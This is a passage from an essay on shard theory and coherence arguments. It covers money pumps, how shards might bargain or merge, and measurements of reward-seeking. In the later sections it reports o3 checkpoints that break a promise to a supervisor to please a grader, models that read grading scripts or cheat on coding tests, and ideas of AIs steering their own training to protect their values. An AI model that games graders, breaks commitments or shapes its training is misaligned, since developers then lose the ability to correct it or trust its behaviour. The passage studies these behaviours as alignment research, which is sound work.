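The argument for independence is similar. Suppose an agent prefers a dog to a diamond, but prefers a half chance of a diamond to a half chance of a dog. It has a ticket with a half chance of winning a diamond, and it knows that if it wins, someone will offer to swap the diamond for a dog. It would accept, so the ticket is in effect a half chance of a dog. The agent therefore pays a small fee now to cancel the later offer, even though it could refuse the offer for free.

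Some of Gustafsson's arguments depend on others:

| Condition | How the agent loses | Other conditions assumed |
|---|---|---|
| No cycles of preference | It pays at the start to avoid later trades | None |
| Completeness | It pays at the start to avoid later choices between unranked options | None |
| Transitivity | Gustafsson turns the remaining violations into cycles | Completeness |
| Independence, weak form (diluting two options never reverses a preference) | It pays to cancel a later offer | None |
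| Independence, full form | Gustafsson turns the remaining violations into reversals | Completeness and transitivity |
| Continuity | It pays a fixed fee for an arbitrarily small change in its chances | The other three |

He says the argument for continuity falls just short of being a money pump, because the exploiter takes a tiny risk of having to give something up.

The gated-sum agent meets all four conditions as long as it stays in one place. Gustafsson assumes that an agent's preferences don't change during a decision problem, so his arguments apply to this agent only if we combine its choices from both places. The combined preferences form a cycle, because the agent prefers one dog to three diamonds (in the park), three diamonds to a third of a diamond (anywhere), and a third of a diamond to one dog (in the office).

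We could break the cycle by counting a dog in the park and a dog in the office as different outcomes. Gustafsson allows this only if it can be rational to care about the difference, so his conclusion depends partly on a judgement about what is worth caring about. That judgement is easy in our example, because the agent carries the same dogs from one place to the other and gains nothing by it.

The economist Peter Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, defends expected utility without appealing to an exploiter. He starts with an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41. The difference seems small compared with the price of the car, but the man realises that if he already had the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.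 Buying the radio with the car would be a context-dependent choice that he can predict he would regret.

Hammond proves that an agent's preferences between pairs of consequences must be complete, transitive and independent if they are to explain its behaviour in every finite decision tree as the avoidance of predictable regret. Continuity doesn't follow, so he assumes it separately.

Completeness comes from Hammond's definitions. He counts an agent as indifferent between two options if it could choose either without regret. An agent might prefer 1.1 diamonds to 1 diamond but not rank a dog against either amount. Under his definition, it is indifferent between the dog and each amount, so its preferences violate transitivity rather than completeness. Someone who thinks agents can reasonably leave options unranked would reject the definition.

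Hammond's theorem rules out opposite preferences in the park and the office if the agent visits both in turn, because the same preferences must explain its decisions in both places. But if chance decides which one of the two places the agent will see, the theorem allows its preferences to depend on the result. To obtain a single utility function for both possibilities, Hammond adds the assumption that the preferences in each possible state of the world come from one common ranking. For an agent that only ever sees one of the two places, this assumption rules out opposite preferences without any appeal to regret.

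### Does an agent have to rank every pair of options?

Completeness has attracted the most dispute. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that an agent can avoid exploitation without it. He modelled an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and a veto. If the dog-shard and the diamond-shard formed such a committee, the agent would not trade a dog for a diamond or a diamond for a dog. A trader can't exploit this agent, because it never accepts a trade that either shard opposes. But no utility function represents its preferences, because a slightly larger diamond would not persuade it to give up the dog. Wentworth had financial markets in mind, where two people trade only if both expect to gain.

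Thornley went further and said that the theorems the general argument relies on don't exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem identifies the preferences that a utility function can represent, but it isn't about losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns policies that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. One reply to Thornley was that he had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and that the term should cover any theorem linking some kind of self-defeating choice to some kind of inconsistency. But the general argument needs a theorem that meets Thornley's narrower definition.

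Thornley then turned to money pumps. Suppose an agent has 1.1 diamonds and doesn't rank a dog against either 1.1 diamonds or 1 diamond. It might trade its 1.1 diamonds for the dog and then the dog for 1 diamond, but its preferences don't force it to make either trade. It can avoid the loss by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Once it has traded 1.1 diamonds for the dog, it refuses to trade the dog for 1 diamond.

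According to Thornley, this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive and it can think ahead about offers it knows are coming. Suppose the agent turned down A, and the rule now stops it from choosing B, which is worse than A, and leaves it with C. If C were worse than B, it would also be worse than A by transitivity. Turning down A could then only have led to something worse, so an agent that thought ahead would have chosen A.

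Gustafsson's own pump against incomplete preferences is harder to avoid. Suppose the agent has 1.2 diamonds, and a trader makes it the following offers in order, stopping as soon as it accepts one:

1. 1.1 diamonds
2. 1 diamond
3. a dog
4. the same dog without its collar

If the agent refuses every offer, it keeps its 1.2 diamonds. Suppose it doesn't rank either version of the dog against any of these amounts of diamond. Then at the last offer, it might choose either the dog without a collar or the 1.2 diamonds. If it refuses the dog with its collar when the trader offers it, the agent could end up with the dog without one, which is worse, and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to the dog with its collar. It would therefore take the dog with its collar as a precaution.

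When offered 1 diamond, the agent is therefore choosing between 1 diamond and a dog, and might choose either. This makes refusing the first offer risky, because the agent could end up with 1 diamond, which is worse than 1.1, and couldn't end up with anything it prefers to 1.1. So it accepts 1.1 diamonds, although it could have kept 1.2.

Thornley's rule also blocks this pump. After refusing the dog with its collar, the agent won't take the dog without one, and after refusing 1.1 diamonds, it won't take 1. It can therefore refuse the first offer without the risk of later accepting a worse one.

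Gustafsson had already considered rules like this. He argues that the agent has no reason to follow such a rule at the last offer. By then the dog with its collar is no longer available, and it doesn't matter that the agent could have had it earlier. If the agent doesn't prefer the diamonds to the dog without a collar, it isn't irrational to choose the dog.

That claim about rationality is plausible, but the general argument depends on a prediction about AI systems. A system that remembers what it has refused could follow Thornley's rule whether or not rationality requires it, and doing so would prevent losses without conflicting with any of its preferences. Thornley therefore has the stronger argument about incomplete preferences. Thornley also points out that Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, the full form of independence and continuity all assume completeness, so they fail if the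 argument for completeness fails. The arguments against cycles and for the weak form of independence don't assume completeness, so they are unaffected.

### Gains from agreeing in advance

In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), John Wentworth and David Lorell withdrew Wentworth's earlier claim for a different reason. They accepted that a committee with vetoes can avoid losses, but argued that it misses gains. We can adapt their pizza-topping example to a small diamond, a large diamond and a dog. Both shards prefer the large diamond to the small one. The diamond-shard ranks the dog below both diamonds, and the dog-shard ranks it above both.

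Suppose the agent starts with either the small diamond or the dog, with equal probability. It then gets one offer, which is equally likely to be a dog or a large diamond.

| The agent has | The offer | Result with vetoes | Result without vetoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | Dog | Small diamond | Dog |
| Small diamond | Large diamond | Large diamond | Large diamond |
| Dog | Dog | Dog | Dog |
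| Dog | Large diamond | Dog | Large diamond |

With vetoes, the agent ends up with a dog half the time, a large diamond a quarter of the time and a small diamond a quarter of the time. If the shards agree beforehand to give up their vetoes, it still ends up with a dog half the time, and with a large diamond the other half. Both shards expect to do better. The agent now ranks all three options, with the large diamond first, the dog second and the small diamond last.

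Agreements can work even when the offers are less balanced. Suppose an offer of a large diamond is three times as likely as an offer of a dog. If both shards gave up their vetoes completely, the agent would have a dog only a quarter of the time, and the dog-shard would be worse off. But the dog-shard can agree to give up its veto with probability 1/3. The agent then has a dog half the time, as before, and a large diamond the other half.

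Wentworth and Lorell argue that some agreement of this kind is available whenever an agent prefers one option to another and doesn't rank a third against either. If no such trio exists, a utility function already represents the agent's preferences, except that it can't distinguish unranked options from equally good ones. They conclude that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them. They add that this means someone could earn money by arranging the missing agreements in any market that doesn't already behave like a single utility maximiser.

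They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof, and list several weaknesses. If the shards disagree about how likely the offers are, there may be no agreement they both want. The shards also ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make the agreement. If they did look ahead while trading, the value of an option would depend on what the agent could later exchange it for, and this can change over time.

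The argument is also weak because it assumes that the agent vetoes every trade between options it doesn't rank. An agent that doesn't rank a dog against a diamond may accept an exchange as readily as refuse it. If it takes the dog when it has the small diamond, and the large diamond when it has the dog, it gets the same results as the agreement without ranking the dog against either diamond. The example therefore shows only that an agent can end up worse off if it refuses every trade between unranked options.

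An agent's memory also affects what a theorem can establish. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem (Wentworth, 2024)* assumes that each action depends only on the time and the current state, and that the agent's values concern only the final state. Shah's trick of fitting a utility function to whatever the agent does would not work in this setting, because the trick assigns utilities to whole histories. But the agent can't follow Thornley's rule either, unless the current state includes a record of the options it has refused.

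### Having no preference and having opposite preferences

The gated-sum agent ranks every pair of options, because it gives each option a score. But it has opposite preferences in different contexts, and Thornley's rule helps much less with such reversals.

Suppose the agent has traded its nine diamonds for three dogs in the park, and in the office the trader offers it one diamond for the dogs. Thornley's rule forbids this trade, because the agent has already turned down nine diamonds. But in the office the agent prefers one diamond to the dogs, so following the rule means acting against its preference there. Thornley's guarantee doesn't apply, because it assumes transitive strict preferences and this agent's combined preferences form a cycle.

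An agent with no fixed ranking of dogs and diamonds is in a better position. Suppose that, in both places, it accepts any exchange rate between a quarter of a diamond and four diamonds per dog as reasonable. It may buy the three dogs, and it may also be willing to sell them for one diamond. But it doesn't prefer to sell them, so it can refuse without going against its own preferences.

| Argument | No preference between dogs and diamonds | Opposite preferences in the park and the office |
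|---|---|---|
| The trades in the park and the office | No loss if the agent follows Thornley's rule | Loses eight of nine diamonds without foresight |
| Paying at the start to avoid later offers | No loss if the agent follows Thornley's rule | Loses even with foresight, unless it can commit itself |
| Agreement between shards | A gain if the agent would otherwise refuse all unranked trades | A gain from using one exchange rate in both places |

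The case for consistency is therefore considerably stronger against context-dependent preferences than against incomplete ones. But instead of changing its values, the agent in the park could find a way to bind itself before it reaches the office, for example by leaving the dogs with a friend. It would then avoid the trader's scheme and still prefer diamonds at work.

Real shards could have both problems, adding up their bids in most contexts and vetoing certain trades in others. In that case, an argument about one kind of inconsistency wouldn't settle what happens to the other.

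### Whether training penalises inconsistency

Gustafsson says it is irrelevant whether anyone is likely to face a money pump, because he is asking which preferences are rational. He doesn't claim that preferences without cycles are useful. Predictions about a trained agent, though, depend heavily on how often it faces money pumps and whether the losses affect its reward.

Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that the costs of incoherence put pressure on an agent to become more goal-directed. How strong that pressure is depends on the prices the agent is offered. If it can buy and sell dogs at one diamond each, with a 1 per cent fee on each trade, a trip through the park and the office reduces nine diamonds only to about 8.82. The agent would lose half its diamonds after about 35 such trips, whereas the trader with the extreme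 prices takes eight-ninths of them in one trip.

The length of a training episode matters too. Suppose each episode includes both places, and the reward is the number of dogs and diamonds the agent has at the end. An agent that keeps its nine diamonds gets a reward of 9, and one that makes both trades gets 1, so training would tend to make the trades less likely. But if only one episode in a thousand includes the trader, the trades lower the average reward by 0.008 per episode, and other influences on the reward could easily outweigh that.

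Now suppose that each episode takes place entirely in the park or entirely in the office, and that training rewards dogs in the park and diamonds in the office. An agent with opposite preferences in the two places then gets the highest reward. Training would strengthen this inconsistency, even though the agent could lose a lot because of it once it started carrying things between the two places.

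Wentworth and Lorell suggest that evolution or gradient-based training might shape an agent's preferences in advance, even if the agent never thinks ahead. That would remove the need for its shards to negotiate. But the agreement in their argument makes both shards better off by their own values, while training changes an agent in whatever way increases reward. Training would have the same effect as the agreement only if the reward happens to track what the shards value.

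Arguments about ideal agents also apply less well to real agents because real agents have limited foresight. Hammond (2025), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, says that earlier work on rational choice in decision trees, including his own, has seriously limited relevance because it ignores possibilities that an agent had to leave out of its model. A chess program, for example, can't follow every line of play to the end, so it stops at some point and estimates how good the position is. Hammond shows that an agent can still maximise expected utility within such a shortened model if it uses these estimates in place of final outcomes. But an agent whose model covers only its time in the park could do this perfectly and still sell its dogs when it gets to the office.

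Even if training penalises the trades, it won't necessarily give the agent one exchange rate. It could instead strengthen a shard that makes the agent refuse to deal with that trader, or one that keeps the agent from carrying dogs into the office. Either change would prevent the loss in training, but the agent would still value dogs and diamonds differently in the two places.

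## As an agent grows more capable, would its shards merge, bargain or be displaced?

An agent that can predict its own behaviour may notice that it buys dogs in the park and sells them cheaply in the office. If it can also change how it makes decisions, it can correct this itself instead of waiting for training to do so. Researchers disagree about what would happen to its shards. They might merge into one utility function, or stay separate and bargain. The shards that plan might crowd out the others, or a drive to obtain reward might replace them all.

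### A utility function that the shards choose

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about decision theory and AI safety, asked Turner whether a shard-based agent would eventually turn into something like an expected-utility maximiser. Turner thought a wide range of such agents would, though he called this a fairly mild claim. His example was an agent with one shard that values dogs and another that values diamonds. The dog-shard might make the agent daydream about dogs at work, so that it does its job badly and ends up with fewer dogs and fewer diamonds. Both shards would do better if this stopped, so Turner expected that the agent, given enough time and ability to modify itself, would settle on a way of deciding that avoids such losses.

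In Turner's view, the utility function is a tool that the shards adopt, so they can reject one that would lead to something they dislike. A function that counted dogs and diamonds might be maximized by filling the universe with the smallest objects that technically qualify as either. Shards that formed around ordinary dogs and diamonds would bid against adopting this function if the agent could foresee the result. Turner also expected the agent to treat its utility function as a rule of thumb for situations it was likely to meet, and not to spend much computation on bizarre ones.

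Dai asked why the agent would stop at a rule of thumb. He argued that an explicit function that fully represented both values would prevent the shards from conflicting even in unforeseen situations, and would make it easier for the agent to merge with others. He also had three worries about safety. The shards might not be very intelligent, and might choose a bad function by mistake. The function might suit the AI's shards but not humans, whose own shards differ in content and relative strength. Competition might force AIs to become more like optimisers before they were ready, much as humans find it hard to stop their own AI arms race.

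Turner's safeguard works only for bad outcomes that the agent foresees, and a more powerful search will find more outcomes that the agent didn't foresee when it chose its utility function. The shards could keep the power to reject individual plans, but then the agent's choices would still depend on which shards were active, so the merger would be incomplete. If the shards gave up that power, Dai's first worry would apply in full.

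Where the agent chooses its utility function could matter too. The agent described earlier can get 1 dog or 3 diamonds in the park, and 3 dogs or 1 diamond in the office. In the park, its activation strengths make a dog worth four diamonds. If it permanently fixed that exchange rate there, it would get 4 dogs and no diamonds from a visit to each place, so the diamond-shard would lose even the 1 diamond it gets now. Fixing the office rate would likewise leave the dog-shard with no dogs. A rate between 1/3 and 3 diamonds per dog would give the agent 3 of each, but the agent couldn't find such a rate from its current activation strengths alone.

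### Bargaining between shards

In that example the shards face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by acting selfishly but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. If the dog-shard decides in the park and the diamond-shard in the office, each can either insist on what it values or concede the larger prize to the other.

| | Diamond-shard insists in the office | Diamond-shard concedes in the office |
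|---|---|---|
| Dog-shard insists in the park | 1 dog, 1 diamond | 4 dogs, 0 diamonds |
| Dog-shard concedes in the park | 0 dogs, 4 diamonds | 3 dogs, 3 diamonds |

Whatever the diamond-shard does, the dog-shard gets one more dog by insisting, and the same holds the other way round. If there is only one round, both insist. If the rounds continue, each shard could concede for as long as the other does and insist for ever after a betrayal. A shard that betrays the other gets 4 now and 1 in every later round, instead of 3 each time. With probability δ of a further round after each one, cooperation pays if

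3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ)

which holds when δ is at least 1/3.

Udell expects large, sophisticated shards to play negotiation games of this kind. They are in the same brain and can influence one another only through their connections, the body's movements and what the brain learns to predict. He imagines them converging on the common rule through these negotiations, much as people test general moral principles against their intuitions about particular cases. Small shards that don't plan take no part, and the larger ones work around them.

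One commenter doubted that shards in a brain use sophisticated game theory with each other, and thought that a single goal-directed shard, or several that merge, might preserve an AI's values instead. The doubt is reasonable, because the strategy in the example requires the dog-shard to represent the diamond-shard, remember what that shard did in the office, and withhold its own concession if the diamond-shard had insisted. Nothing in the juice story gives a shard these abilities. Training that rewarded the agent's total after both visits could produce the cooperative result without them, but then the shards wouldn't be bargaining.

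### From reflexes to agents

Richard Ngo, an alignment researcher who used to work at OpenAI, complained that shard theorists were so focused on refuting the idea of a rational utility maximiser that they ignored the most interesting question about shards, which is how rational agents emerge from them. Pope and Turner had written that most shards are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Ngo wanted to know how such simple parts combine into larger ones that pursue goals, an idea he traced to Marvin Minsky's book *Society of Mind*. Another reader objected that the theory starts with reflexes such as "if there is a diamond nearby, go to it", and later describes shards that have beliefs and desires and negotiate, without explaining how the reflexes become such shards.

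Turner agreed there was a substantial gap. He said he had written about the question once in some detail and had been working on pseudocode for how an agent made of shards might plan and reflect. But he had burned out before getting past the introductory material, partly because readers told him they already knew it. He had decided to run experiments instead.

Ngo's own proposal for the middle is value systematization, in which an agent learns to represent its previous values as examples or special cases of simpler and broader ones (*Value systematization*, Ngo, 2023). His clearest human example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian. This person may once have valued honesty for its own sake, but now values it only when it increases welfare, and lies when lying does more good. In shard terms, a coalition has formed that leaves the honesty-shard with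 almost no power.

Two opposing pressures determine how far this goes. The first is simplicity, which favours a few broad values. Neural networks have a bias towards simple solutions, and developers often reinforce it with techniques such as weight decay. The second is conservatism, Ngo's name for preserving existing values. Gradient descent changes a network only a little at a time, and developers may want to avoid sudden changes because they make a system unreliable.

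Simplification can also remove a value entirely. Suppose an agent values dogs, cats, horses and diamonds, and the first three merge into a single concern for animals. The diamond-shard then makes up a large part of what the agent still has to represent, so dropping it would simplify the agent's values considerably. Ngo also describes values narrowing instead of broadening. An AI that values acquiring resources, but trains only where money is the available resource, may come to value only money.

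A commenter asked why an agent that values X, Y and Z would rewrite itself to value W, even if W summarised all three. The commenter suggested that the agent could use W as a quick guide and keep checking its plans against X, Y and Z. Ngo replied that the old values are often poorly defined. A person with two conflicting moral rules may have no way to decide between them, and a broader principle provides one. The commenter answered that people do eventually decide, so they must already be weighing the rules somehow.

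Ngo's reply is more convincing for honesty than for diamonds, because people disagree about what counts as a lie but rarely about what counts as a diamond. An agent with clearly defined values can resolve conflicts between them by setting a rate at which to trade one for another, without inventing a new value. Systematization is therefore most likely for less clearly defined values such as honesty and obedience, which are the ones developers would most like an AI to keep.

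### Coalitions that might last

Ngo also considered why the process might stop early. *Coalitional agency* (Ngo, 2024) treats goals as subagents that understand their situation well enough to protect themselves. The agent's aim of systematizing its goals has to bargain with the goals themselves. Outside incentives affect the bargaining but don't dominate it. Early goals can lock in influence and keep it when others become more intelligent, as Ngo says his childhood goals still do. An AI that pursues one extremely simple goal at the expense of everything else is a limiting case, in which the aim of systematizing has unlimited bargaining power.

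Ngo's result requires treating shards as subagents, an important departure from Pope and Turner, who deny that they are. He thinks the assumption is plausible for a subagent that corresponds to a whole worldview, and less so for smaller ones. He also has no proof that internal agreements would hold. A later version of the agent may be under great pressure to break a promise that an earlier, less intelligent version made. Ngo suggests that breaking it would give still later versions a reason to break promises too, so an agent has something to gain from a habit of keeping them.

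Ngo later argued that a weighted sum of utilities is also a poor way for a coalition to combine its members' goals. Suppose one shard values dogs, another values diamonds, and the agent has ten free hours, in each of which it can find one dog or one diamond. If each shard's utility is the number of its favoured item found, a weighted sum tells the agent to spend all ten hours on the item whose shard has the larger weight. With equal weights, the agent is indifferent between all divisions of its time, and a tiny bribe could make it spend all ten hours on dogs. The shards could toss a coin, but an expected-utility maximiser can't prefer a coin toss to both of its results, and the loser would have a reason to back out afterwards. Ngo therefore expects coalitions to agree on procedures, such as votes or "I cut, you choose", that each member does best by following honestly.

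The example depends on linear utilities. If each shard's utility is the square root of the number it gets, an equally weighted sum is highest when the agent spends five hours on each. Ngo's point about future decisions is stronger. The shards can't anticipate everything the agent will face, and a share in a procedure protects them in cases where fixed weights might turn out badly.

*Is "VNM-agent" one of several options, for what minds can grow up into?* (2024) raises the possibility that minds could develop towards several stable forms. A VNM-agent (von Neumann–Morgenstern agent) always maximises the same utility function. People who take such an agent as their model of rationality may become more like it, and so may language models trained on text about it. Other ideas of what a mind should be might reinforce themselves in the same way.

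The post's tentative example is an economy, which gets better at producing what people want but has no fixed utility function. Suppose two people have £100 each, and one of them fears a flood. If there is a chance of flooding, she spends £60 on barriers. If no flood comes, she has £40 left to influence what shops sell, while the other person still has £100. What the economy "prefers" without a flood therefore depends on whether a flood was possible, which violates the independence condition. The author admits not knowing the mathematics of how an economy would protect itself against thieves or invaders, but also doesn't know the mathematics of how a VNM-agent would stop new goals from taking over parts of its mind.

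Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, described a hypothesis that even a weak concern for the distant future would eventually displace an agent's other concerns, such as honesty. He knew of no good argument for this, and noted that an agent that values honesty would give a low rating to any plan to stop valuing it. But he accepted that, other things being equal, an agent that cares only about the distant future will outcompete one that also cares about something else, in the sense of having more effect on the distant future. The post's author replied that such an agent might still not outcompete others in the ordinary sense, because it might create agents with different values. For example, an agent that wanted to develop a single branch of mathematics might do best by creating researchers who loved mathematics in general.

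### Takeover by the shards that plan

According to researcher Lawrence Chan's December 2022 summary of shard theory, the theory's proponents expect control to end up with "agentic" shards, which pursue a specific goal strategically in every context. These shards can steer the agent away from situations that activate their rivals, which also prevents later reward from strengthening those rivals.

The agent that avoids the park shows how this could begin. It takes the street with probability 0.72, so about 36 per cent of its searches are for dogs (0.28 × 0.82 + 0.72 × 0.18), compared with half if it went to both places equally often. If every search brings the same reward, the dog-shard gets less reinforcement than the diamond-shard, and the gap will grow if the diamond-shard's extra influence makes the agent avoid the park more often.

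Chan gives a simple model of the long run. Each shard has a number, and the agent follows one shard at a time, with probabilities given by the softmax of these numbers. If the diamond-shard's number exceeds the dog-shard's by d, the agent follows the dog-shard with probability

1 / (1 + exp d)

This is 50 per cent when the numbers are equal, 27 per cent when d is 1, and 0.7 per cent when d is 5. Reward keeps raising the other number, so the dog-shard loses influence even if it doesn't weaken.

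But Chan's model gives each shard one number for all contexts. If activation strengths depend on context, as in shard theory, reward in the street may not weaken the dog-shard in the park. The diamond-shard would then control the agent while it stayed out of parks, but could lose control on the first unplanned visit. The takeover would be permanent only if something weakened the unused dog-shard. Chan mentions regularization, which includes weight decay. If weight decay removes 0.1 per cent of an unused connection's strength at each training step, about 37 per cent remains after 1,000 steps and 0.7 per cent after 5,000. Connections that the dog-shard shares with useful circuits would survive, though.

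People, such as the applicant who turns down law school, guard against value drift in a similar way. Udell also mentions people who avoid heroin because a drug-seeking shard would lead them to neglect everything else they care about. People may also be able to influence reinforcement after the event. One proponent of shard theory described receiving a compliment from a friend and deliberately thinking about the careful work that had earned it, hoping to strengthen the habit of careful work and not the desire for approval. He admitted he had no rigorous argument that this would work.

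An AI can protect its values like this only if it has some control over its training. A robot that chooses where to go has a good deal of control, while a language model usually can't choose its next training task. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo lists ways in which AIs might gain more control, such as writing or labelling their own training data, choosing what to explore, or persuading people to change the training. Without such control, the agent will keep ending up at the park during training, and reward there will keep strengthening the dog-shard.

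### Replacement by reward-seeking

Chan himself expected a different outcome, in which training would favour pursuit of reward itself over pursuit of its imperfect substitutes. Training selects for agents that get more reward, and as the range of tasks grows, fewer things other than reward correlate with it in all of them. Suppose some tasks reward the agent for dogs, others for diamonds, and a third kind for seashells. A dog-shard does well in only the first kind, while an influence that works out what the current task rewards, and pursues that, does well in all three.

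An agent with a separate narrow shard for each kind of task could match this performance. If training introduced a fourth kind, the reward-seeker could adapt at once, while the other agent would have to form a new shard. Chan's argument is therefore strongest where training keeps producing unfamiliar tasks and the agent can tell what they reward.

One reader objected that developers don't want their systems to exploit reward, and will change the training if they notice this happening. Chan replied that developers must use some measure to decide when to change or stop the training. Together, the training and the developers then select for agents that score well on both the reward and that measure.

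Ngo doubted that an agent would keep pursuing reward. Pursuing reward is a simple value during training, but once training stops there may be no reward to pursue, and the value doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. Further systematization would then push the agent towards values that apply everywhere. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, had suggested that an AI could care about the reward it would get if its current situation were included in training. Ngo thought this had too many unclear cases to be stable, for example when an AI's actions affect whether developers train on them.

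### What o3 did when its beliefs about reward changed

A model that pursues the approval of a grader, the automated process that scores its outputs, behaves exactly like one that does what its developers want, as long as the grader rewards what they want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2026) separated the two by changing what models believed about graders.

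They trained models on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, because models often recognise a grader preference stated in the prompt as a test. In one version the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and users prefer single ones, and in the other these preferences are reversed. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how an AI responds. The researchers then gave both versions of the model ordinary tasks and compared their behaviour. The documents had to name two opposed parties, because in early trials a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and adopted the style.

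To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, except that the copy trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training of that copy and to the original model's lean towards the grader.

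They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from a reinforcement-learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader rose during the run, whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or European law. Its choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on more realistic agentic coding.

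In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. Højmark and colleagues gave one version documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and gave another version the reverse. These are the rates at which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
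|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gated sum gives one way to read these numbers. With two possible actions, the difference between their scores equals the logarithm of the odds. Let G be what the grader's preference adds to the score of the action it favours, and let L be the same for the leadership. Swapping the two preferences changes the difference in scores by 2(G − L). Between the columns, the odds of breaking the promise differ by a factor of about 2 for the early checkpoint and about 68 for the late one, so G − L rises from about 0.4 to about 2.1. This test can't show whether G rose or L fell, but the coding results suggest that G rose, since the leadership's influence changed little relative to that of users or European law.

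Other evidence points the same way. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Schoen and colleagues that some o3 checkpoints often searched for the grading script and read it. They also cite Anthropic's 2026 work on its Claude models. In about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned one. For Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training.

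Training can also strengthen the tendency directly. Højmark and colleagues tested models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. On one style preference, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. The cheating version of Kimi K2.5, another open model, shifted by 15 points, compared with 2 for the original.

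This is good evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning on its own leaves a language model indifferent to what its grader rewards. It only partly supports Chan's prediction, because a strong grader-shard, active in settings that resemble training, would explain the results as well as a model that had replaced all its values with reward. Højmark and colleagues say that a model may reason about graders in agentic tasks but not in ordinary conversation. Their measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect some other goal. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, so a released model may behave differently.

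### Telling the outcomes apart

Researchers could test all four predictions on agents trained in the park and the office, if they compared more and less capable versions.

| Prediction | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| Merging | More capable agents use one exchange rate in both places, even for offers unlike those in training, and the rate gives weight to both values |
| Bargaining | Each shard concedes in its own place, but stops if researchers disable the other's concessions |
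| Takeover | The agent increasingly avoids the park, and shards that plan gain influence over those that don't |
| Replacement | The agent drops both dogs and diamonds as soon as it believes that reward depends on something else, in familiar and unfamiliar places alike |

Merging and successful bargaining would be hard to tell apart by observing the agent's ordinary behaviour, since either can produce 3 dogs and 3 diamonds. The test in the second row requires access to the agent's internals, because researchers would have to find the circuits through which the diamond-shard concedes in the office, switch them off, and see whether the agent began insisting on dogs in the park.

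## Have context-dependent goals been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have to find a shard in a trained network before they can intervene on it. A dog-shard would be a group of neurons or connections whose activity depends mainly on dogs, and it would influence decisions strongly in some contexts and weakly in others. Altering it would predictably make the network pursue dogs more or less than before, while leaving its treatment of diamonds mostly unchanged. Researchers can't identify shards from an agent's choices alone, because different sets of shards can produce the same choices. Finding a component that tracks dogs isn't enough either, since an agent whose only goal was to find dogs would also need one.

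Turner cites a network that steers a mouse through mazes as evidence that real systems develop several context-dependent shards. Other researchers had trained the network to study how agents learn the wrong goal.

### Agents that learned the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one training rewarded. They trained agents on simple video games in which two possible goals coincided, and then separated the goals.

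| Game | What training rewarded | Change in the test | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the level | Coin in a random place | Ran to the right-hand end, usually ignoring the coin |
| Maze, first version | Reaching cheese in the top-right corner | Cheese in a random place | Went to the corner |
| Maze, second version | Reaching a yellow line | A red line and a yellow gem | Went to the gem 89 per cent of the time |
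| Keys and chests | Opening chests, which outnumbered keys two to one | Keys outnumbered chests two to one | Collected every key before opening the last chest |

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports the same preference for colour in smaller mazes without dead ends. The agent's pursuit of keys is the closest parallel to the juice story. Only chests brought reward, but picking up keys was a step towards it, and the agent came to pursue keys it had no use for. It sometimes even tried to reach the pictures in the corner of the screen that showed the keys it was already carrying.

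More varied training reduced the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a replication in which an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level then found coins anywhere in the level.

Training in CoinRun used two learned components, an actor that chooses moves and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were highest beside the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor walked through it all 114 times it got there, leaving the place where the critic's estimates were highest. So the actor and the critic had learned different substitutes for the coin in the same training run.

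Apart from the critic's estimates, all this evidence is behavioural. Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralisation by behaviour. The agent gets little reward, but assuming it is pursuing some goal explains its movements better than assuming it has none. This definition could fit an agent that cares only about the corner or one with a strong corner-shard and a weak cheese-shard.

### Cheese or corner

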